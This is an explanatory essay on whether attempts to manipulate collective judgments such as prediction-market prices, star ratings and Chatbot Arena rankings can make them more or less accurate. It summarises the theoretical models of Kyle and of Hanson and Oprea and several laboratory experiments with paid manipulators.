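# When attempts to game a collective judgment make it more accurate

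## What it means for an attack to improve a judgment

An aggregate judgment is a single verdict, price or score computed from many participants' inputs. Examples include a restaurant's average star rating, the price of a bet on an election, and a chatbot's place in a ranking built from users' votes. People rely on such judgments because they can combine more information than any one participant has, and that reliance gives others a reason to falsify them.

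A manipulator is a participant who wants the judgment to take a certain value, whatever the truth. A seller wants more stars, and a company that builds AI models wants a higher rank on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed in simulations on past votes that a few hundred rigged votes can raise a chosen model's position. Election odds attract manipulators for other reasons. Levy (2026) reported in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* that a candidate could cite favourable odds to raise money or win endorsements, and that voters who see long odds against their side might stay home.

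Manipulation usually makes a collective judgment less accurate. But some designs pay other people to correct the distortion, and a few economists have argued that this payment can make the judgment more accurate than it would have been without the attack.

The argument began with prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. The simplest contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Settlement is the event, measurement or ruling that decides who gets the money. On Polymarket, one of the larger exchanges, each dollar of backing creates one Yes share and one No share, and after settlement the holder of the winning share redeems it for $1. Until then, the shares trade at whatever price buyers and sellers agree on. A Yes share at 65 cents implies a chance of about 65%, because traders who think the event is more likely than that expect to gain by buying,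 and those who think it is less likely expect to gain by selling.

Trading on prediction markets registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). By April 2026, Polymarket and its rival Kalshi together handled about $24 billion in a single month, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

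### Strengthened, robust or corrupted

An attack strengthens a judgment if it makes the judgment more accurate than it would otherwise have been, and corrupts it if it makes it less accurate. The judgment is robust if it ends up about as accurate as it would have been without the attack. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a market would have priced it at 55 cents without an attack. A manipulator buys until the price reaches 75. If other traders bring it back to 55, the price is robust. If they bring it to 59, the attack has strengthened it, since the error has shrunk from five cents to one. If they bring it down only to 68, the attack has corrupted it.

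All of these results depend on the price the same market would have shown without the attack, which nobody observes. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) raise this problem with studies of historical manipulation attempts. To address it, they randomly assigned 817 markets to have their prices pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five or left alone, and used the untouched markets to estimate how prices would have moved without interference. Later traders undid part of the change, but a difference was still visible after 60 days.

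Defenders of prediction markets often argue only that attacks fail. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, told Levy that in a heavily traded market "the pricing will snap back, and you'll simply lose money". If he is right, such markets are robust, but a price that snaps back to 55 when the true chance is 60 is as wrong as it was before the attack. Showing that attacks improve accuracy requires comparing prices with and without manipulators over many events, because a single event either happens or doesn't, and its outcome can't show whether 55 or 59 was the better forecast.

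The evidence that manipulation can improve accuracy is uneven. In their summary of earlier research, Dai and colleagues list a theoretical model in which a manipulator can improve accuracy, laboratory markets in which accuracy stayed intact, and real attempts whose effects on prices soon faded. Only the first of these involves an improvement. In another laboratory study, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that single-minded, well-funded manipulators can destroy a market's ability to produce informative prices and can mislead the people who forecast from them.

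An attack could in principle make a price more accurate and still leave the people who read it worse off, if they stop trusting it. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody had manipulated anything.

### Why a false price pays others and a false rating does not

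In the earlier example, a manipulator has pushed the price of a contract with a true chance of 60% to 75 cents. Someone who sells one contract at that price collects 75 cents now and has a 60% chance of owing $1, an expected cost of 60 cents, so the seller expects to gain 15 cents. If the manipulator pushes the price to 90 cents, the expected gain is 30 cents. A participant who moves a distorted judgment back toward the truth in this way is a corrector, and the corrector's expected gain, after costs, is the correction profit.

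The total reward grows faster than the distortion, because a bigger gap also leaves room for more trades. If it takes 100 contracts to move the price by one cent, a trader who sells from 75 cents down to 60 sells 1,500 contracts at an average gain of 7.5 cents, or $112.50 in all. If the price starts at 90 cents, the distortion is twice as large, but the reward is four times as large, because the trader sells 3,000 contracts at an average gain of 15 cents, or $450.

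This is also how an attack could make the price more accurate than it was before. Suppose it costs $100 of research to learn that the true chance is 60%. While the price is 55, a trader who knew the truth could buy 500 contracts at an average gain of 2.5 cents, for a profit of $12.50. Nobody will spend $100 for that, so the error stays. Once a manipulator has pushed the price to 90, the research pays for itself several times over, and a trader who has done it will sell until the price falls to 60, not 55. That trader profits at the manipulator's expense, so the manipulator has in effect paid for information that the market lacked.

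Other traders may instead bet that an unexplained jump will fade, and sell until the price is back at 55. The price then recovers but is no more accurate than it was before the attack. If those traders act first, they also remove most of the reward for doing the research.

The profit is also uncertain. On a contract sold at 75 cents, the corrector loses 25 cents six times in ten and wins 75 cents the other four. The trade makes money on average, but the corrector needs enough money to cover the losses.

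Now take a product with 100 reviews that average 4.0 stars. The seller adds 20 fake five-star reviews, and the average rises to 4.17 (500 stars over 120 reviews). A reader may notice, say because the 20 reviews all appeared on the same afternoon, but earns nothing by answering them. An honest four-star review takes time to write and moves the average by less than two thousandths of a star, and any benefit goes to later shoppers. Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *The Market for Evaluations*, describe evaluations as public goods, which people are likely to underprovide for this reason. If the seller added 100 fakes instead, the average would be 4.5, and the reader would still earn nothing by answering.

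An attack may also strengthen a rating without any corrector. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, a theoretical analysis, finds that fake praise makes a forum more informative if firms with better products post more of it, and less informative if firms with worse products do. The improvement therefore depends on which firms cheat most, and averaging stars does nothing to ensure that the better firms do.

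### Judging one attack, or a system that expects attacks

The economist Robin Hanson has made the boldest case for manipulators. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he answered the objection that coal and oil interests would willingly lose money in a climate prediction market if false prices helped them defeat clean energy laws. He replied that such manipulators would be good for the market, and his argument depends on the difference between two ways of judging manipulation.

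One can judge a particular attack ex post, or after the fact, by holding everyone else's actions constant. Manipulation works by this standard, because the price rises as the manipulator buys more. One can also judge manipulation ex ante, or beforehand, by averaging over everything a manipulator might want and everything the traders might know. In this case the other traders' actions are not constant. They expect to win money from manipulators, so the prospect of meeting one leads them to trade more and collect more information. Hanson counts manipulation as a form of noise trading, which means trading unrelated to information about the outcome. More noise trading attracts more informed traders, who know something that the price does not yet reflect. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives the formal model.

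The two ways of judging can disagree about the same set of events. Suppose 100 markets have an average error of five points when nobody has a reason to manipulate them. Once manipulators become a known danger, traders do more research, which cuts the error to three points in 90 of the markets, but attacks succeed in the other ten and leave an error of 15 points. The average error falls to 4.2 points, so the system is more accurate ex ante, even though ten of its prices are badly wrong ex post. The outcome of a single attack therefore neither refutes nor supports Hanson's claim. If legislators were reading those ten prices, a small gain in the other 90 does little to make up for the errors.

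The ex ante argument also requires traders to expect that there might be manipulators. If nobody suspects a manipulator, the prospect of manipulation cannot draw in extra research beforehand, and any correction has to come from traders who react to the false price. Hanson does not present the result as a guarantee. He concedes in the post that the theory makes assumptions and that the laboratory and field data do not cover every contingency.

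### Five questions to ask of each design

Whether attacks on a market, a review site or a method of checking AI systems lead to correction depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can anyone else detect the error at an affordable cost? Giberson, in *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, points out that a rich trader who wants to move the price looks much like a rich trader who honestly disagrees with it. A corrector does not have to prove intent, only to find out that the price is wrong, but the likeness still causes trouble. Traders who discount a manipulator's orders may also discount those of an insider with real news, as a reader of Hanson's post objected. Cheap information helps. In the model of *Reputation Markets*, which treats payments for rating online content as a kind of market, assessments become harder to manipulate as information gets cheaper or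 better. Rasooly and Rozzi found the same tendency in practice: prices were harder to manipulate where another platform ran a market on the same event, so that traders could look up a second estimate.

2. Do correctors gain by correcting the error, and gain more when it is larger? The $1 contract meets this condition and the star rating does not. A flat fee for each error reported would meet half of it. Where the reward does grow with the error, small distortions are the ones most likely to survive. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their trades may have had lasting effects because a shift of five points still left plausible-looking prices.

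3. Do correctors have the access, money and time to act? Many markets are nearly empty. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's US congressional races and found that 87% held under $10,000. In the market on the Los Angeles mayoral election, where a typical trade was under $10, a Kalshi contract rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of a fake poll, as PBS Wisconsin reported. A thin market is cheap to correct as well as cheap to attack, but the reward shrinks along with the cost. If ten contracts move the price by a cent, instead of 100, the $112.50 in the earlier example becomes $11.25, and it is hard to see who would keep watch for that. Time matters because a donor may act on a false price an hour before someone corrects it.

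4. Does something that the attacker cannot move settle the payment? Buying contracts on an election does not change the count of votes. But some contracts pay $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at its start, and Dai and colleagues describe how a holder can trade Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to tip the result. A corrector who was right about where Bitcoin was heading then loses, and the attacker collects. Other judgments have no outside event to settle them at all. In those cases a person or a model has to rule on who was right, and the ruling becomes the thing to attack.

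5. Who pays the correctors, and does the payment continue when attacks stop? In the worked example the manipulator pays, by buying at 75 cents what is worth 60. Giberson accordingly treats manipulators as a subsidy to informed traders. If that were the only income, a market that scared off its manipulators would also lose the people who guard it, and the next attack would meet less resistance. Kalshi has another source of money. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades there and found that traders systematically overbet Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Market makers, the firms and individuals who stand ready to buy or sell at quoted prices, collect that surplus, and it helps to cover what they lose to better-informed traders. The overbettors thus help to fund informed trading whether or not anyone is attacking.

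## A market model in which a manipulator raises accuracy

Hanson and Oprea based their argument that manipulators can raise accuracy on the model of insider trading in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In that model, a trader with private information makes money even though everyone else knows that such a trader may be present.

### An informed trader hidden among random orders

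The simplest version of Kyle's model has one round of trading in an asset whose true value, v, will become public later. Everyone starts with the same estimate of v, p₀. The variance of v around that estimate, S, is the estimate's average squared error, so a typical error is √S.

Noise traders place orders that have nothing to do with v. Their net order averages zero and has a standard deviation of s contracts. One informed trader knows v and chooses an order, x, to maximize expected profit. A market maker sees only the total of these orders, not who placed them, and sets the price at the best estimate of v given that total.

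The market maker raises the price by a fixed amount, λ, for each contract of net buying. This makes the informed trader hold back, because each extra contract raises the price of all of them. The expected profit on x contracts is (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). An order of that size moves the price halfway to v, on average. The market maker knows that an informed trader will behave like this, and needs a λ that makes the price right on average. Kyle proves that only one linear solution satisfies both of them:

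- The price impact of one contract, λ, is √S/(2s).
- The informed trader's expected profit is s√S/2.
- The error variance that remains after trading is S/2.

The amount of noise, s, affects the informed trader's profit but not the remaining error. The informed trader chooses orders that vary as much as the noise traders' orders do, so half of the variation that the market maker sees is information, whatever s is. If s doubles, the informed trader doubles the order and the market maker halves the price response, so the price is as accurate as before, but the informed trader earns twice as much at the noise traders' expense.

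In Kyle's model, noise makes information more valuable but does not make prices more accurate. Hanson and Oprea's result depends on how people respond to that increase in value.

### Why only the unexpected part of a manipulator's order moves the price

Hanson and Oprea add a trader who cares about the price itself as well as about money. This manipulator has a target price, and the penalty for missing it grows with the square of the distance, so missing by $10 is four times as bad as missing by $5. The other traders do not know the target but know its average and how much it might vary. Hanson and Oprea find that the average target has no effect on prices and more uncertainty about the target can increase average accuracy.

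A simplified version shows why. Suppose the manipulator does not know v and maximises trading profit minus k(p − t)², where p is the price, t is the target and k measures how much the manipulator cares about the price compared with money. If the others expect a target of m on average, they expect the manipulator to order 2k(m − p₀) contracts. The market maker subtracts that expected order from the total before inferring anything from it. The remainder of the manipulator's order is k(t − m)/(1 + kλ), which depends only on how far the target is from what people expected.

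Suppose the market maker expects the manipulator to buy 80 contracts, and moves the price by 10 cents for each contract above or below that number. If the manipulator buys 120, the price rises by $4, because 40 contracts were unexpected. If the manipulator buys 50, the price falls by $3, and if the manipulator buys nothing, it falls by $8. The manipulator therefore has to buy 80 contracts just to keep the price where it was.

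The unexpected part of the order is more noise to everyone else, so it raises s, which raises the informed trader's profit. The price becomes more accurate only if the higher profit leads someone to acquire information who otherwise would not have.

### An illustration with a research cost

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a contract pays $1 for every thousand units that a factory will produce next year. The public estimate of the payoff is $100, with a typical error of $20, so √S = 20 and S = 400. Noise orders have a standard deviation of 50 contracts. Anyone can find out the exact output by spending $700 on research. The decision about research is simpler than in Hanson and Oprea's model, where traders also decide how much information to collect.

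Without a manipulator, a researcher would expect to earn 50 × 20 / 2 = $500 from trading, which does not cover the $700 cost of research. Nobody does the research, so the price stays at $100 and the error variance at 400. If a manipulator with an uncertain target raises s from 50 to 100, the expected trading profit rises to 100 × 20 / 2 = $1,000. One trader then does the research, and the error variance falls to 200. The typical error falls from $20 to about $14.

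A second researcher would not follow. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the expected profit of each of N traders who all know v as s√S/((N + 1)√N). With two researchers and s = 100, each would earn about $471, less than the research costs. More noise would bring in the second and then the third, with diminishing returns:

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Traders who do the research | Remaining error variance | Typical error |
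|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 contracts | 0 | 400 | $20.00 |
| 70 to 148 | 1 | 200 | $14.14 |
| 148 to 242 | 2 | 133 | $11.55 |
| 242 to 350 | 3 | 100 | $10.00 |

A manipulator who raised s from 50 to 65, or from 100 to 140, would therefore change nothing. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), an early draft by Hanson and Oprea, stated without qualification that more uncertainty about the target increases accuracy, whereas the published article says only that it can.

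Even when the manipulator improves accuracy, the improvement is only on average. With s = 100 and one researcher, the price moves halfway to the truth but also picks up a random error of about $10. In about 35% of cases, the price ends up further from the factory's true output than the $100 estimate that would have stood without an attack.

The manipulator supplies $750 of the $1,000 that the researcher expects to collect, and the ordinary noise traders supply the other $250. But a sponsor who wanted an accurate price could pay instead. *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers* (Tetlock and Hahn, 2007) shows that someone who needs a market's information to make a decision will subsidise trading in it when the market is thin. In the factory example, a sponsor could place random orders that raise s from 50 to 70, at an expected loss of about $340. The researcher would then expect to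 collect just enough to cover the cost of the research. A manipulator who raises s to 100 makes the price no more accurate than such a sponsor would.

The illustration also assumes that the market maker can tell whether anyone has done the research. If the market maker were certain that nobody had, it would keep the price at $100 however large the orders were, and a trader who had secretly done the research could trade at that price without limit. If research is secret, a trader will probably do it only some of the time, and more often when there is more noise.

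### What happens when the assumptions fail

Suppose the factory's manager already knows the output and trades on it, and nobody else can find it out at any price. The error variance is then 200 when s is 50, and it stays at 200 when a manipulator raises s to 100. The manager makes an extra $500, but the price is no more or less accurate than before.

*Reputation Markets*, much like Hanson and Oprea's model, has a manipulator with uncertain aims and users who can pay to learn the truth, but the uncertainty about those aims does not affect accuracy. Its structure comes from Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, in which many small traders who dislike risk decide whether to buy information. The value of information to such a trader depends on how much it reduces the uncertainty left after seeing the price. More noise makes the price less informative,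 so more traders buy information, until the price is informative enough that the next trader does not think the information worth its cost. The manipulator changes how many people are informed, but the accuracy of the price depends only on the cost and quality of the information and on how much traders dislike risk.

Some noise is still necessary in this kind of model. Without it, the price would reveal everything the informed traders had paid to learn, so nobody would pay. But then the price would contain no information, and it would be worth paying again. A manipulator can supply the noise that resolves this contradiction, though adding more does not help further.

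The models disagree because they make different assumptions about who does the research. In the factory example, one or two large traders who are indifferent to risk hold back their orders to protect their profits, and each new competitor makes the price reflect more of the information. That probably describes an obscure market better than a presidential election market with thousands of traders, where Grossman and Stiglitz's assumptions seem more natural. If so, manipulators would improve accuracy most in markets that attract hardly any research.

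#### Correctors with too little money

Hanson and Oprea assume that traders are indifferent to risk and have no budget constraints. The informed trader must be able to double an order when the noise doubles. Kyle notes that his result would disappear if the informed trader disliked risk.

A budget limit has the same effect. Suppose the factory's manager can afford to trade only on the scale that was best when s was 50. When a manipulator raises s to 100, the manager's orders make up a fifth of the variation in total orders instead of half, and the error variance rises from 200 to 320. The attack makes the price less accurate, even though the manager's expected profit rises from $500 to $800. If nobody had been informed beforehand, the same attack would have made $700 of research worth paying for, and the error variance would have fallen from 400 to 320. Whether a manipulator helps can therefore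 depend on whether the market was already well informed.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of money by simulating an election market. Traders have limited budgets and receive noisy signals about public opinion, and one rich trader, a "whale", persistently overvalues or undervalues the contract. The whale moves the price in proportion to its share of all the money in the market. The other traders usually bring the price back, but this takes longer if they learn slowly or herd, copying the market price instead of using their own information. Traders in the simulation cannot buy better information in response to the whale, so it tests how well a market recovers from an attack, not whether an attack can make the price more accurate.

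Rich traders may also correct the price. In a model by the economist Christoph Siemroth, people with more money to invest have more reason to buy information, because they can use it on a larger scale, and a few of them can move the price in the right direction. Whether informed traders can correct a manipulated price depends on how much money they have compared with the manipulator.

#### Manipulators who know the truth

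The manipulator's orders count as noise only if they are unrelated to v. But the people with the strongest reason to manipulate a market often know the most about its subject. Suppose the factory's owner knows the true output and wants to keep the price at $100, so buys when the output is bad and sells when it is good. Let s be 100, as before, and let the owner trade an extra 5.8 contracts for each dollar of difference between the true value and $100. These trades cancel out much of the information in the researcher's orders. The error variance is then 300 instead of 200, even if the market maker knows that the owner trades this way.

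Concealment is expensive for the owner, however, because the researcher's expected profit rises to about $2,600, most of it from the owner. That profit would attract a second researcher, and competition between the two would reduce the error variance to about 210. The harm lasts only if no one else can get the information.

In this model, the manipulator cannot change v, but a manipulator can change it in contracts like the five-minute Bitcoin bets that Dai and colleagues studied.

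#### Attacks that nobody expects

The market maker must know the average push to subtract it. Suppose an informed trader is active and s is 50, so that each contract of net buying raises the price by 20 cents. If a manipulator whom nobody expects buys 100 contracts, the price rises by an unwarranted $20. The average squared error goes from 200 to 600, compared with 400 in a market with no information. If the market maker had expected those 100 contracts, they would not have moved the price.

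Kyle also analyses a market with many rounds of trading, in which the informed trader sees each new price and trades again. As the time between rounds approaches zero, the price comes to reflect all of the private information by the end of trading. An informed trader could therefore undo the $20 push in later rounds, unless it came at the last moment, but the correction would be too late for anyone who had already acted on the false price. In a market with no informed trader, nobody can tell the push from real news. This may partly explain why the small random pushes by Rasooly and Rozzi, which no trader had reason to expect, were still visible after 60 days.

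### A manipulator who does not mind losing

In the simplified model, the manipulator's expected order, 2k(m − p₀), grows with k, the weight the manipulator puts on the price relative to money. The model cannot describe a manipulator who cares only about the price, because that person would want to place an infinite order. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) studies this case. Its example is a junior academic up for tenure who would gladly lose money to raise the price of a contract on how often other researchers will cite one of the academic's papers.

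The model uses a market scoring rule, an automated system in which traders take turns changing the current probability. The rule gives each probability a score that depends on the outcome, and each trader receives or pays the difference between the scores of the new and old probabilities. In one common version, with a scale of $100, a trader who moves the probability from 50% to 80% gains $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it does not. A trader who cares about money does best, on average, by moving the probability to exactly what they believe.

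Huang and Shoham analyse a market with one honest trader, who has some private evidence, and one manipulator, who has none and wants the final probability to be as high as possible. If the manipulator trades last, nothing stops them. If the manipulator trades first, the result depends on what the honest trader suspects:

- If the honest trader knows who the manipulator is, they ignore the manipulator's trade and the attack fails.
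- If the honest trader does not suspect a manipulator at all, the manipulator imitates someone with the strongest possible evidence, and the honest trader believes it. This produces the largest distortion.
- If the honest trader is unsure, the manipulator varies the claim at random among the strongest kinds of evidence.

The manipulator varies the claim because always making one that is rare among honest traders would give them away. Suppose the honest trader thinks the first trader is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator, and that only one honest trader in 100 would have the strongest possible evidence. If manipulators always claimed to have it, the chance that such a claim was honest would be about 1%, and the honest trader would ignore it. A slightly weaker claim would then be more convincing. The suspicion also hurts honest traders with strong evidence, because others partly discount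 what they say.

The price in these cases cannot end up more accurate than in an honest market, because traders get their evidence free and cannot buy more. The results therefore do not contradict Hanson and Oprea's, but they show how much Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders doing research. Huang and Shoham also object that Hanson and Oprea assume everyone knows the average and variance of the manipulator's target, which makes it unsurprising that traders can cancel out the average. They add that the theorem does not apply to market scoring rules.

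Their remedy for the unsuspected manipulator is to limit how far a trader can move the probability in one turn. An honest trader with moderate evidence soon reaches the probability they believe in and moves it by less than the limit, which reveals what they know. A manipulator who imitates the strongest evidence usually keeps pushing for longer. The market can therefore stop once all but one of the traders have revealed their evidence, and ignore any further trades the last one wants to make.

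Huang and Shoham tested the rule in simulations with two to four traders. In the best cases, stopping early left an error a tenth as large as letting trading run to the end. With small enough limits, the manipulator was the last to stop more than 80% of the time in most of the two-trader markets, compared with 50% by chance. In the rest, the two prices were nearly identical. The rule worked less well when honest traders also often had strong evidence, since they then looked more like the manipulator, and very small limits sometimes made the price less accurate.

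The rule has a weakness if a manipulator can open two accounts, because stopping when one trader is left would leave one of the false claims in the price. Smart and colleagues suggest limiting trade sizes or budgets in election markets to reduce the influence of rich traders, but such limits also restrict the traders who correct the price. The limits do little harm when traders already have the evidence. When someone has to pay for it, as in the factory example, a limit that kept s below 70 would stop the manipulator from funding the research, and a limit on the researcher's own orders would make the research even less profitable.

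## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

In a laboratory market, experimenters set the asset's value and control what each trader knows about it. They can also run the same market with and without manipulators, a comparison that real markets lack. But traders in these experiments received their clues free and could not buy better ones, so the experiments leave out an important part of Hanson and Oprea's argument, that manipulators can improve prices by making research profitable. They do test whether traders see through a manipulator and whether false prices mislead the people who rely on them.

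### Manipulators who bear their own trading losses

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports eight sessions with 96 people, 12 to a market. The asset they traded was worth 0, 40 or 100. If it was worth 40, half of the traders learned that it was not worth 0 and the other half learned that it was not worth 100. No trader knew the value, but together they had enough information to work it out.

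In the sessions with manipulators, half of the traders also received a bonus that rose with the median trading price, and they bid more for the asset. The others, who knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices, accepted lower prices (a median of 55, against 60.9). This makes sense because a high bid from someone who may be chasing a bonus is weak evidence that the asset is valuable, and a trader who gives that bid less weight will sell for less.

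The average squared error was slightly lower with manipulators, but the p-value was 0.739. If manipulators had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four. The result is compatible with a small improvement, no change or some harm, and eight sessions are too few to tell which. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* notes that single-asset markets like this one did not fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators, which left less accuracy for an attack to damage. The experiment is evidence that prices can withstand manipulation, but it does not show that manipulators make them more accurate.

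The manipulators' incentive was also weaker than it looks. Each lost money on their own bad trades, but all of them benefited from a higher median price, so each would have preferred the others to do the buying.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers whom a manipulator would want to deceive. Eight traders exchanged tickets worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a clue that was right two times in three. Five observers without clues watched the trading and earned 250 units of experimental money for guessing the value correctly. In some sessions, four of the traders could earn up to 200 extra units if the observers guessed a target value, which was either 0 or 100 and was unrelated to the tickets' true value.

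The manipulators raised the average price by seven points when the target was 100 but had no effect on prices when it was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

Those observers could see every bid (an offer to buy at a stated price), every ask (an offer to sell) and every trade as it happened. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, later showed new participants only the price histories from the same markets. They measured how often a forecast matched the best guess that someone with all eight clues would have made. For rounds in which seven of the eight clues agreed, their estimates imply the following rates:

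| What the observers saw | Without manipulators | With manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid, ask and trade | 83% | 76% |
| Price history only | 76% | 54% |

The 54% is not statistically different from a coin toss, and groups of three who forecast together did no better. The 76% for observers who saw everything also counts against the original conclusion, because in this analysis the manipulators significantly reduced their accuracy too, though by much less.

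The manipulators had a larger effect on bids and asks than on the prices of completed trades. Observers could apparently allow for this if they watched the orders arrive, but not if they saw only the prices, which is all that someone reading a market's odds in a news story sees.

### Manipulators paid only for the damage they do

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, designed their experiment to favour the manipulator. They had in mind a wealthy terrorist willing to lose money in a market if false prices sent the security forces to the wrong place. As in the previous experiment, eight traders had clues that were right two times in three about an asset worth 0 or 100. The manipulator knew the true value and had four times as much cash as an ordinary trader, which was a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay could reach $12.50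 a round and depended only on how much the forecasters watching the market staked on the wrong outcome, not on trading profits or losses.

A manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 rounds, and the other traders knew only that there might be one. The manipulators had all traded in an earlier session, while the ordinary traders were new to the game.

The correlation between average prices and the prices that all the clues together justified was 0.69 without manipulators and 0.02 in the session with them. Extra money in the market does not explain the drop, because the correlation was 0.59 in a comparison session that gave ordinary traders more cash. In the session with manipulators, the forecasts of people who had taken part in an earlier session had no detectable relation to the true outcome. Novices' forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with it, so they would have done better without looking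 at the market.

The manipulators had no common strategy. In the last four rounds, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat by taking part in more than 80% of the trades. On average, though, prices were about eight points from 50 when a manipulator was active, compared with 16 otherwise. A price near 50 can hide the truth even if it doesn't persuade anyone of a falsehood.

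The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, while the ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. Hanson and Oprea's argument requires manipulators to lose money to the traders who correct them. Knowing the asset's true value must have helped the manipulators, but it may not be necessary for making a profit. Veiga and Vorsatz (2010), in *Information aggregation in experimental asset markets in the presence of a manipulator*, used a robot with no information about the asset's value, which bought early in each round and sold later whatever the price. It also made money, although it raised the average price only when the asset had its lowest possible value and some traders knew that value exactly.

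#### What the unfilled orders still revealed

The manipulators in the experiment by Deck and colleagues took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and asks. The unfilled orders therefore came mostly from ordinary traders and still carried information about the asset's value. In manipulated rounds, asks outnumbered bids by an average of 4.0 when the asset was worthless and by 1.9 when it was worth 100, a statistically significant difference. Average prices in the same rounds, 55 and 59, did not differ significantly. The five forecasters who earned the most relied on the balance of bids and asks, while the five who earned the least followed the price.

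This remedy is hard to apply. Asks outnumbered bids in both cases, so a forecaster who treated a surplus of asks as a sign of low value would often have been wrong. The comparison also covers only eight rounds of each kind. And as Deck and colleagues point out, a manipulator who knew that forecasters were studying the unfilled orders could place misleading ones. The traders in the earlier experiment had placed such orders.

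The study's main weakness is that it had only one session per treatment. The thirty forecasters who watched the manipulated market all saw the same eight traders and four manipulators, so the results do not show whether a different group of traders would have coped better. The study shows that determined manipulators can make a market useless, but it provides little evidence of how often they would succeed.

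#### A manipulator with ordinary resources

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, found that a much weaker manipulator did serious damage. Twelve people traded an asset worth 20, 40 or 80. In half the rounds in the main treatment, one of them became a manipulator, with the same cash and shares as everyone else. The manipulator's pay rose with the gap between the last price of the round and the median price, and trading losses did not reduce it.

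The manipulators did their heaviest buying in the last ten seconds. Compared with markets without manipulators, the average pricing error was about five units larger over the whole round and about ten units larger at the end. Other traders knew how the manipulators were paid, so they knew that any manipulation would push the price up. Some apparently tried to profit from this by offering more shares for sale in the last ten seconds, but they did not offer enough to hold the price down.

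In the rounds without a manipulator, traders still knew that there might be one. This possibility discouraged trade, whereas Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts that it should attract more. The gap between the best bid and the best ask widened from about 20% of the price to nearly 30%, fewer shares changed hands, and prices were no more accurate. This is not a full test of the theory, because traders could not do extra research, but it suggests that the fear of being misled by a manipulator's orders can outweigh the hope of profiting from them. The traders were right to be unsure of themselves, since they answered correctly only 53% of the time when asked whether a manipulator had been present.

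Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also tried a penalty. If at least eight of the other 11 traders guessed that manipulation had taken place, a manipulator who had traded would lose money instead of gaining it. About a fifth of the potential manipulators then chose not to trade, and the rest bought less aggressively. Prices became about as accurate as in the markets without manipulators, but the other traders remained cautious and the gap between bids and asks stayed wide.

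### Accurate prices that managers do not trust

The experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* measured how much people who rely on a market price lose by being suspicious of it. It had 14 groups, each with eight traders and four managers. There were three possible states of the world and a contract for each. Every trader knew one state that was not the true one, and together the traders knew enough to identify the true state. The managers saw the prices of all trades and then voted on a policy. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, a wrong policy lost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned 100. A manager who cared only about the average payoff should therefore have voted for the policy that matched the highest-priced contract, as long as that contract was right more than 62.5% of the time.

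In some rounds, two of the traders would gain if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Half of the groups learned before each round whether such manipulators were present, while the other half knew only that there was a 50% chance of this.

When there were no manipulators, the highest price identified the true state in 93% of the rounds where everyone knew this and in 95% of the rounds where they didn't. Suspicion made prices somewhat more volatile but no less useful. Yet the managers' votes followed the highest price only 76% of the time when they didn't know whether there were manipulators, compared with 89% when they knew there were none. In the rounds with unfounded suspicion, their votes earned an average of 237 units, more than a third less than the 374 they could have earned by following the price every time.

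Real manipulators reduced the accuracy of the highest price to 75% when the experimenters announced them and 68% when they did not. Both figures are still above 62.5%, so managers would have gained by following the market. Instead, their votes earned less than the 100 units they could have had by always choosing the status quo. Beyond becoming cautious, they sometimes voted as if a high price were evidence against a policy. When they knew that there were manipulators, they cast 30% of their votes for a policy that the market did not favour.

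The managers could have checked whether the highest price was at least four times the next highest. When it was, the highest price indicated the correct answer in 25 of 28 manipulated rounds. The managers might have trusted the market more if they had known this. The paper proposes telling managers how similar markets have performed, but does not test whether that would help.

### Why the experiments reached opposite results

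| Experiment | Manipulators | Direction of the push | Did trading losses reduce their pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | 6 of 12 traders | Always up | Yes | No measurable change in error |
| Oprea and colleagues | 4 of 8 traders | Varied | Yes | Little or no harm to observers who saw every order |
| *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* | 2 of 8 traders | Varied | Yes, but the prize was much larger | Highest price right 68–75% of the time, down from 93–95% |
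| Comerton-Forde and Putniņš | 1 of 12 traders | Always up | No | Closing price much less accurate |
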